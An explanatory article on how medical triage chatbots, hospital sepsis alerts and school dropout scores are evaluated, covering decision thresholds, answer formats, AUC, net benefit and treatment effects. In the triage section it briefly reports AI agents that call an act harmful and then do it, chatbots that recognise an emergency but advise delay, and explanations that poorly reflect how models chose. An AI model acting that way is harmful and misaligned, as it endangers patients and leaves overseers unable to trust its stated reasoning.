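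Advice to go to hospital should depend on whether the chance of an emergency exceeds a decision threshold, not on proof of respiratory failure. A decision threshold is the estimated probability above which acting is better than not acting, given how bad each error would be. Suppose that staying at home during a real emergency is 49 times as bad as making a needless trip to hospital. Going is then better whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. If a chatbot correctly estimated the chance at 10%, it could describe an emergency as unlikely, but it should still advise going.

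An answer that mentioned the raised carbon dioxide but told the patient to wait would therefore get full marks on a benchmark that checked only whether the explanation included that sign. Checking only the recommendation would catch the error, but a developer couldn't tell from the result whether the model had missed the sign or had recognized it but given the wrong advice.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found the same gap in a different field. The chatbots gave insufficiently urgent advice in 23 of 415 answers about emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24–48 hours. In their explanations, they often recognized that the patient had deteriorated severely or could no longer stay safe, but justified the delay by saying that a standard emergency sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. AI agents can show a more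 extreme form of this gap by calling an act harmful and then doing it.

The written explanation may also be a poor guide to how a model chose its letter. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) cite related work on smaller models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Features representing medical content were active while those models processed the case, but inactive when they chose a letter. According to the peer review file of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and it did not reliably distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same vignette.

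### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The 64 answers about emergencies came from only four vignettes, which covered two illnesses in two versions each. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. One referee objected that the 960 answers were not 960 separate tests, because the variations in race, sex and circumstances had mostly left the answers unchanged.

After the same referee questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. However, the researchers ran these cases later in January, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Combining these answers with those for the original emergencies gives 33 failures in 192 answers, or 17%.

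Neither 17% nor 52% estimates how often ChatGPT Health fails real users in an emergency, because that depends on which emergencies they bring to it and how often. The results are good evidence that it underestimated this asthma attack. They also suggest that it does worse when the danger comes from how an illness is likely to progress than when the symptoms are unmistakable, but two illnesses are weak evidence for a general rule.

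### Letters and free text

Every message in the test told ChatGPT Health to write a short explanation, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. Each message also told it to use only the information provided and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined the effect of such instructions in two studies, reported in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*.

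The researchers wrote their own scenarios, including an asthma attack that called for emergency care. They gave that scenario to five models 25 times in each of two formats, changing only whether the model answered by choosing a letter or in free text. When choosing a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of its 25 answers, GPT-5.2 in four and Gemini 3 Flash in six. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. No other instruction had a comparably large effect when tested separately, including the ban on clarifying questions, which is unsurprising because nobody would have answered them.

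The second study used the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and circumstances. The researchers also rewrote each vignette as a message that a patient might type, keeping all the facts, and a physician checked the messages. Six models answered both wordings, once with a letter and once in free text.

| Wording | Form of answer | Right urgency, all 60 vignettes | Not urgent enough, four emergency vignettes |
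|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text had helped three models in the asthma case, but here it lowered scores slightly, from 81.8% to 78.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 9.2 points and GPT-5.3 Instant lost 7.5, while three of the six models changed by less than a point. The effect was much larger on the four emergency vignettes, where patient-style messages with free-text answers produced a failure rate close to the original 52%.

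The cases probably explain part of the reversal. Language models helped write the first study's scenarios, and some were more clear-cut than the originals. The patient with ketoacidosis, for example, had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing rapidly. The first study also changed the models' background instructions and the answer format at the same time, and it left measurements out of some messages.

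The conversion of free text into one of the four levels, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues emphasize most, cannot by itself explain why the results pointed in opposite directions, because both studies converted free text and also read letters directly. A more likely explanation is that the conversion did little harm when a model plainly told the patient to go to the emergency department, as in the new asthma case, and more harm when the advice fell between two levels. In an earlier version of the article, which covered only the first study, the researchers argued that natural conversation corrects triage failures. They now say that this does not hold in general.

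### "Today" on a four-point scale

Two language models converted the chatbot's free-text answers to levels on an urgency scale, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore advice that depended on later events. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results, the chatbot typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, getting medical care that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no level for "today" between "within 24–48 hours" and "now". The models often chose "within 24–48 hours", which the benchmark counted as an error.

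A patient who followed this advice would probably still have reached the emergency department. Someone with ketoacidosis would either get a high ketone reading or be unable to test, and the advice in both cases was to go there. When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. On the four emergency vignettes, whenever the judges scored a free-text answer to a patient-style message as too low, they placed it at 24–48 hours, not at a less urgent level.

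Using a keyword search, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages gave such conditional advice, making more urgent care depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question. Requiring the model to choose a letter reduces a conditional answer to a best guess, and a judge who ignores conditions discards the part that would send a sicker patient to hospital. But the models wrote new answers for each format, so the study cannot separate changes in their advice from changes in how it was scored.

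The form of the answer does not explain every failure. In all four combinations, the models chose the emergency department in no more than a third of answers to the asthma vignette without findings. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers did not agree with the answer key that this patient had to go to the emergency department, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues describe their missed emergencies as cases that "no experienced clinician would delay". One reviewer does not outweigh three physicians working from guidelines, but a model can lose marks on this vignette for a judgment that some doctors would share.

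The asthma vignette with findings is stronger evidence against ChatGPT Health. The six models in the replication chose the emergency department in all 12 runs when given the original message and instructions, while ChatGPT Health answered the same message with "within 24–48 hours". The letter format therefore cannot be the whole explanation. ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini at the time, so a weaker model may be part of the explanation, and so may the way OpenAI had set up the product. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product itself because it was unavailable in Australia.

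The replication's 16.7% is also not directly comparable with the original 52%. On the four messages that the replication used, ChatGPT Health failed once, a rate of 25%. Its other failures came from variations that the replication left out, and such variations can change a model's advice. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variations of two vignettes in their first study, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for ketoacidosis in all eight messages without a remark such as a friend's reassurance, but in only one of the eight with such a remark.

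The dispute over letters has little bearing on the original test's findings about a banner that links users to a suicide helpline. In one vignette, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared with all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but with none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. Across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, it appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes. Few people would include blood test results in such a message, but normal results do not reduce the danger.

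### Follow-up questions

OpenAI objected mainly to the study's use of a single message. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context.

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication, but they had answered similar objections before their own article came out. A referee suggested letting the model answer freely and then assigning each answer a level of urgency. The researchers kept the lettered answers because these made scoring reproducible, and added to the article that free answers might have contained more hedging and conditional advice. They also argued that real users would give less complete information than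 the vignettes did, so the model was unlikely to do better in actual use.

Their own results weaken that argument. In the emergency vignettes, ChatGPT Health failed slightly more often with added findings (56%) than without them (47%), though the difference could be due to chance. Users can also supply what they left out when asked. But a chatbot that can ask questions may still give advice too early, as happened in most of the runs by Hua and colleagues, and many participants in the British trial still chose the wrong disposition after a full conversation. The test did leave something out, as OpenAI objected, but it does not follow that including it would have produced safer advice.

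The test has both of the weaknesses Messick describes. Forcing the model to answer with a letter introduces construct-irrelevant variance, since it can change the score on a case that the model would handle well in its own words. Banning questions leads to construct underrepresentation, because triage includes finding out what the patient has not mentioned. The test covered the right decision, how urgently to seek care, but ChatGPT Health users make that decision after a conversation and based on advice that may be conditional.

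Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of the test on a later version of ChatGPT Health, although Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* announced plans to keep testing updates. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested three of them on breathing problems and scored recognition and advice separately. In 50 answers to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 identified all the warning signs 44 times and gave insufficiently urgent advice 4 times, compared with 39 and 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 34 and 11 for Grok 4.1. Each model missed a warning sign more often than it gave insufficiently urgent advice, so some answers that missed a sign still gave sufficiently urgent advice. The questions differed from those in the Mount Sinai test, so the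 lower failure rates do not measure improvement.

Models that assign a probability to each level of urgency avoid the problem of converting prose. Bontrup (2026) tested such models in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*. The best one chose the right level in 72.1% of synthetic cases, which is not accurate enough to replace existing triage software. But with basic information and a tolerated error rate of 5%, it could decide whether about half of users had an emergency, and the software could question the rest further. Probabilities also let a clinic set its own decision threshold instead of accepting one implied by a chatbot's wording.

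*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) proposes scoring patient-facing chatbots on whether they ask enough questions, how clearly they communicate and how well they summarize the case for a clinician, as well as whether they pick the right urgency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test with scripted answers, in which a model receives the patient's ketone reading only if it asks for it. Every model would then be tested on the same patient case, and asking a useful question would improve its score. A trial with people would still be needed to show whether a frightened person at home could answer the question or would follow the advice.

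## Hospital alerts for sepsis

Many hospitals already use risk scores to look for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many less dangerous illnesses.

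One of the most widely used tools is the Epic Sepsis Model. Its maker, Epic Systems, also sells electronic health record software, which more than half of US hospitals and health systems used at the time of the first outside tests of the model, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the software uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, staff get an alert.

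### Ranking patients and treating them

Researchers usually judge a sepsis prediction model by its area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model.

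A nurse or doctor who gets an alert has the different task of deciding whether to treat this patient now, before staff would have done so anyway. The AUC does not show how many alerts will be false, because that depends on the alert threshold and on how common sepsis is among the patients. It also does not show whether staff already suspected sepsis.

Three other measures describe an alert at a particular threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alert goes off. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it stays silent. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

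| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No sepsis | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The alert is right about 895 of the 1,000 patients (40 + 855), so it is 89.5% accurate, but 95 of its 135 alarms, about 70%, are false. An alert that never went off would be 95% accurate. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are 19 times as many patients without sepsis as with it. With the same sensitivity and specificity, two thirds of the alarms would be true if 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, and about 7% would be true if only 10 had it.

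Even specialists can confuse these measures. An October 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, treats an AUC of 0.87 as if the Epic model had identified 87% of high-risk patients. In the study that produced that AUC, the model's sensitivity was 79%, and only 16% of its alarms were true.

### When an alert is worth having

Whether 95 false alarms are a fair price for 40 true ones depends on how bad each kind of error is. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to put both on one scale, called net benefit:

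Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1−p)

Here TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false ones, n the number of patients and p the decision threshold. The fraction p/(1−p) works like a currency exchange rate, as Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, explain. A doctor who would treat at a 10% risk of sepsis accepts nine needless treatments to reach one patient who has it, so each false alarm cancels a ninth of a true one. For the alert above, this gives

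40/1,000 − (95/1,000) × (0.10/0.90) ≈ +0.029.

The alert is then worth as much as one that finds 29 cases per 1,000 patients without any false alarms. Treating all 1,000 patients would score −0.056 and treating nobody would score zero, so using the alert is the best of the three. At a threshold of 40%, a false alarm cancels two thirds of a true one:

40/1,000 − (95/1,000) × (0.40/0.60) ≈ −0.023.

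The hospital would now do better to switch the alert off, even though the software and its accuracy are unchanged. The result turns negative once the threshold exceeds 29.6%, the alert's positive predictive value.

The right threshold depends on what staff do when the alert goes off. If a nurse only takes another set of vital signs, a false alarm takes up a few minutes and the threshold can be low. It should be higher if the alert leads straight to strong antibiotics, which can harm patients who don't need them. The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg give an example in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients, so it is worth taking only if the risk is above 10%. If it lowered the risk by a fifth,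 the threshold would be 5%.

This simple calculation counts every true alarm as a full benefit, even when staff are already treating the patient. Suppose staff were already treating 30 of the 40 patients, and the alarm did nothing for them. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit would fall from +0.029 to just below zero. A hospital therefore has to know when the alarms come as well as how many are true.

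### The first outside tests

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the first version of the Epic model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The AUC was 0.63, far below Epic's figures. At an alert threshold of 6, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

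Wong, Otles and colleagues also compared the alarms with the doctors' use of antibiotics. The model identified 843 patients with sepsis, but 660 of them had received antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. That left 183 patients whom the alert might have helped, or one for every 38 alarms. If only those 183 count as benefits, and the 6,128 alarms for patients without sepsis count as harms, the net benefit is positive only at thresholds below about 3%.

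A researcher on the study said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers considered Epic's definition, based only on billing codes, too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Later tests elsewhere mostly agreed with the Michigan finding, although results varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies totaling 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65.

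Kamran and colleagues examined the timing more closely, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital from 2018 to 2020. Doctors usually suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria for it. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

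| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of these orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all patients developed sepsis, a positive predictive value of 5% is about what a hospital would get by picking patients at random. The usual explanation is label leakage, where a model's inputs contain hints of the outcome it is meant to predict. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that the team suspected some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

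Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without information about doctors' orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, so sepsis may just be hard to predict this early, when the record contains little data. The scoring method may also have somewhat understated performance. It used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis had many more chances to reach a high score because they typically stayed for more than three days, while half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours. That could help explain why the AUC was below 0.5.

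Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes. One such study, by Cull and colleagues (2023), found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider this result very open to bias. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who pay more attention to sepsis may diagnose more of the mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no patient does better.

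### The revised model

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adapt it to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Three studies from 2026 tested the second version: one by Dutta and colleagues; *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Wong, Currey and colleagues; and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues.

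| | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 227,091 at four health systems | 198,494 at one | 31,951 at one |
| Adapted to local patients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff saw the alerts | Yes | No | No |
| AUC per visit | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Positive predictive value at about 60% sensitivity | 13–26% | 20% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, for which Wong, Currey and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. But at 60% sensitivity, which misses four in ten cases, about three quarters or more of the new version's alarms are still false. The score needed to reach that sensitivity also ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alarms or far too few.

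The high AUCs also partly reflect who was in the studies. In two thirds of the visits that Dutta and colleagues examined, the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of these patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia, but that ranking doesn't help clinicians decide whom to treat. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

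The revised model handles the timing problem better, though how much better is uncertain. Wong, Currey and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the alert correctly identified a case, it typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system.

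Dutta and colleagues found no drop in performance when they left out scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order, at least under Sepsis-3, the definition of sepsis used to train the model. This offers limited reassurance because Sepsis-3, in their study, already dates the onset of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so the check removed few scores that the main analysis had counted. Lactate is not part of that definition, and when they left out scores from after the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A summary measure of precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients had also changed, so the fall is hard to interpret.

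Defining sepsis by what doctors order also means that a patient whose sepsis everybody missed, and who therefore got neither a culture nor antibiotics, counts as not having had it. The study would record an alert for that patient as a false alarm, although this is the case in which an alert could do most good. Where staff see the alerts, a false alarm can also count as correct if it prompts a doctor to order the tests and drugs used to define sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

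A warning a few hours before the formal onset of sepsis may still come after clinicians would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The typical warning came 3.4 hours before onset in the study by Dutta and colleagues and 2 hours before onset in the one by Tuttle and colleagues. The cases were different, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

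Tuttle and colleagues also asked what the alerts would be like for the people who receive them. They first used the usual method, which keeps one score per visit. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which nobody could have picked out at the time without knowing when onset would be. They then evaluated the model every hour, starting two hours after admission, and checked each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24.

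Many hospitals mute the alert for some hours after it goes off so that staff don't get the same warning repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. A likely reason is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an alarm too early, which silences the one that would have come at the right time. The version they tested had not been adapted to local patients, and the other two studies found higher AUCs (0.75 to 0.86 over horizons of 4 to 12 hours) when they scored individual predictions. Even so, Wong, Currey and colleagues estimated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

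Dutta and colleagues also calculated net benefit and found the model worth using only at low decision thresholds, where a false alarm matters little. Its positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any score. The score could reasonably prompt a nurse to recheck a patient, but on its own it is weak grounds for a doctor to start treatment. None of the three studies measured whether patients did better.

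### Faster responses and fewer deaths

Better evidence on outcomes comes from another alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a 2022 study of how clinicians used it, reports a sensitivity of 82%. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. At clinicians' request, this version sent an alert only after a sign of organ trouble. That probably made the alerts more believable, but it also delayed some of them.

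In a second study from 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. They included only patients whose alert came before any antibiotics, to avoid crediting it with cases that staff were already treating. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. After adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with earlier confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7%, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Among patients whom the system had also marked as high-risk, the difference was 4.5 points, Medical Xpress (2022) reported. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which is named in the study's disclosures.

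Faster responses would save many lives if they caused the 3.3-point difference, but the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, rated the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. Clinicians may respond sooner on well-staffed shifts or when an infection is obvious, and both could improve a patient's chances regardless of the alert.

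A made-up example shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose that 12% of sepsis patients die on well-staffed shifts and 20% on overstretched ones, and that the speed of the response makes no difference. If 70% of the quick responses but only 30% of the slow ones happen on well-staffed shifts, mortality is 14.4% after quick responses and 17.6% after slow ones. This 3.2-point gap is almost the same as the one in the study, even though responding faster saved no lives. Statistical adjustment removes such a gap only if the researchers have measured what causes it, and they can adjust for a patient's blood pressure more easily than for how busy a ward was.

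The bias could also run the other way. Clinicians may hurry to the patients who look most ill, and those patients are more likely to die, so the true benefit of a quick response could be larger than 3.3 points. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reported that Adams and colleagues called their result an association for such reasons.

Proof that quick responses save lives would not show how many lives the alert saves, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. There is no record of how soon the same staff would have acted without one. The comparison also cannot show which patients benefit from earlier treatment. Outside medicine, too, a risk score can be accurate without showing who would benefit from intervention.

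Other studies compare hospitals with and without an alert. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system. However, hospitals often introduce an alert along with staff training and new treatment routines, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from the software's.

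A hospital could separate them by calculating the score for every patient but showing the alert for only a random half. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a similar randomized study, in which Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested whether an emergency department warning system got antibiotics to patients sooner. Showing an effect on deaths would take many more patients. A trial would need roughly 2,000 sepsis patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 17.6% and 14.3% mortality.

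## School scores for students at risk of dropping out

Schools also use risk scores to decide which students should get extra help before they drop out. About half of respondents to a federal survey from the 2014–15 school year had such an early warning system, according to Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. They studied the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which Wisconsin's education department ran from 2012 to 2023.

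Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) used more than 40 facts about each middle school student, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, race, family income and features of the school, to estimate the student's chance of finishing high school on time. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) reports that schools received a list of their students twice a year, with each name marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk. High school counselors used the predictions mainly to sort new ninth-graders. The state education department advised schools to start with the high-risk students, about 11% of the total. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department did not prescribe what to do for them, and that nobody systematically recorded what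 help they got. Predicting graduation was a subtask of the deployed decision, which was whom to help and how.

Perdomo and colleagues compared the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 students with their later outcomes. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating on time, but students with lower scores graduated less often, so the ranking was sound overall (AUC 0.80).

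The ranking was less reliable across racial groups. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white students had scores of around 0.35 and non-white students had scores closer to 0.6. The scores for non-white students were more accurate, but a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached white students before non-white students who were equally at risk.

### What a red mark changed

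Students get a red mark because they are less likely to graduate, so comparing their graduation rate with that of other students cannot show whether the mark helped. Perdomo and colleagues instead used the cut-offs between the risk categories. The department had set a threshold of 0.785, and DEWS allowed a margin of error of about 0.03 on either side of nearly every score. A student was high-risk if the score plus the margin fell below the threshold, which in practice meant a score below about 0.755. Students above about 0.815 were low-risk, and those in between were moderate-risk.

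A student with a score of 0.754 is practically identical to one with 0.756, but the first gets a red mark and the second a yellow one. If graduation rates jump at that point, the likely cause is the mark, together with whatever help it prompted. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The quantity it estimates is

τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 0.785],

where u is the score plus the margin, and Y(high) and Y(moderate) are 1 if the student would graduate on time with that label and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results on each side of the cut-off, using only students within 0.01 of it, and measured the gap between the lines. They also checked that scores did not bunch up on one side and that students on both sides had similar backgrounds.

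Labeling a student high risk instead of moderate risk raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Labeling a student moderate instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But that estimate used only the 1,888 students closest to the cut-off between moderate and high risk, and it fell to 2.4 points when the researchers doubled the width of the window around the cut-off. Both confidence intervals include zero, so even with nearly a decade of data, the labels may have had no effect.

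The estimate also covers only students near the cut-offs, most of whom graduate anyway, so it cannot show what help did for a student with a score of 0.3. Randomized trials of other early warning systems have not shown this either. In a federal trial with 73 schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and the share of students with low grades did not change measurably. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

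### Ranking schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per student and local incomes. Adding information about individual students raised the AUC by 0.08. Of the 11% of students the full model scored lowest, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% the school-level model scored lowest.

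The researchers argue that this difference doesn't matter for the decision. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it can do so for anyone whose chance is well below 95%, and most students on both lists are in that position. A grade in Wisconsin has about 65,000 students, so a list of 11% has about 7,150. Helping everyone on either list would produce about 360 additional graduates.

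That conclusion assumes that help raises every student's chance of graduating on time by the same number of percentage points. Suppose instead that it enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so. The full model's list contains about 2,790 such students and the school-level list about 2,290, so helping the students on the full model's list would produce about 349 additional graduates, compared with about 286 for the school-level list. But students on the school-level list had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help. The estimates of the effect from the Wisconsin data are too imprecise to show which of these patterns is right.

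School-level information did so well because Wisconsin's school districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Students in the same school tend to have similar test scores and family incomes, and the full model predicted nearly the same chance of graduating for most students within a school. The state has more than 500 high schools, and five of them accounted for 10% of its dropouts. Over 90% of students at those five schools qualified for free or reduced-price lunch.

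A list of schools is also cheaper to produce, and it can guide help that individual scores cannot, such as smaller classes and better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Its main drawback is that it misses struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of students were not high-risk according to the school-level model but had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model.

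The result may not hold elsewhere, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to New York City without further work. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarizes a theoretical model by Shirali and colleagues in which targeting individuals works better than targeting whole groups only when inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. In a 2025 study by Mashiat and colleagues on eviction prevention, targeting individuals worked substantially better than targeting neighborhoods.

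### Who would benefit from help

A dropout score estimates what will happen to a student. A school with too few places on a tutoring program needs to know what the program would change. Suppose that it has one place and two candidates:

| | Risk of dropping out without help | Risk with help | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Student B | 40% | 25% | 15 points |

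A perfectly accurate risk ranking puts A first. Across 100 schools facing the same choice, the program would prevent about two dropouts if every school followed the ranking and about 15 if every school chose B. A risk threshold does not solve the problem, because any threshold low enough to include B also includes A. A school could still choose A on the principle that the worst-off come first, but to justify that choice by its results, it would have to value A's graduation more than 7.5 times as much as B's.

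What the school needs is an estimate of the treatment effect for students with particular characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where Y(1) is the student's outcome with help and Y(0) the outcome without it. A risk score estimates only Y(0). Anyone can check it later against what happened to students who got no help. Nobody can check a treatment effect this way for a single student, because each student either gets help or does not. Estimating it requires comparable students in both situations, preferably assigned at random.

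*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) describes a similar result in a field experiment with over 53,000 college students. In one year, reminders to renew financial aid raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points, from an average of 37%. Targeting the students least likely to renew was detrimental, and students with intermediate chances of renewing were the best targets. Reminding only the half of students chosen by the researchers' preferred rule achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

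Risk is sometimes a better guide. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) reanalyzed five randomized trials, including trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, and class sizes in Tennessee. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more, but the effects varied widely among people with the same risk. Choosing people by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, but in every trial the difference could have been due to chance.

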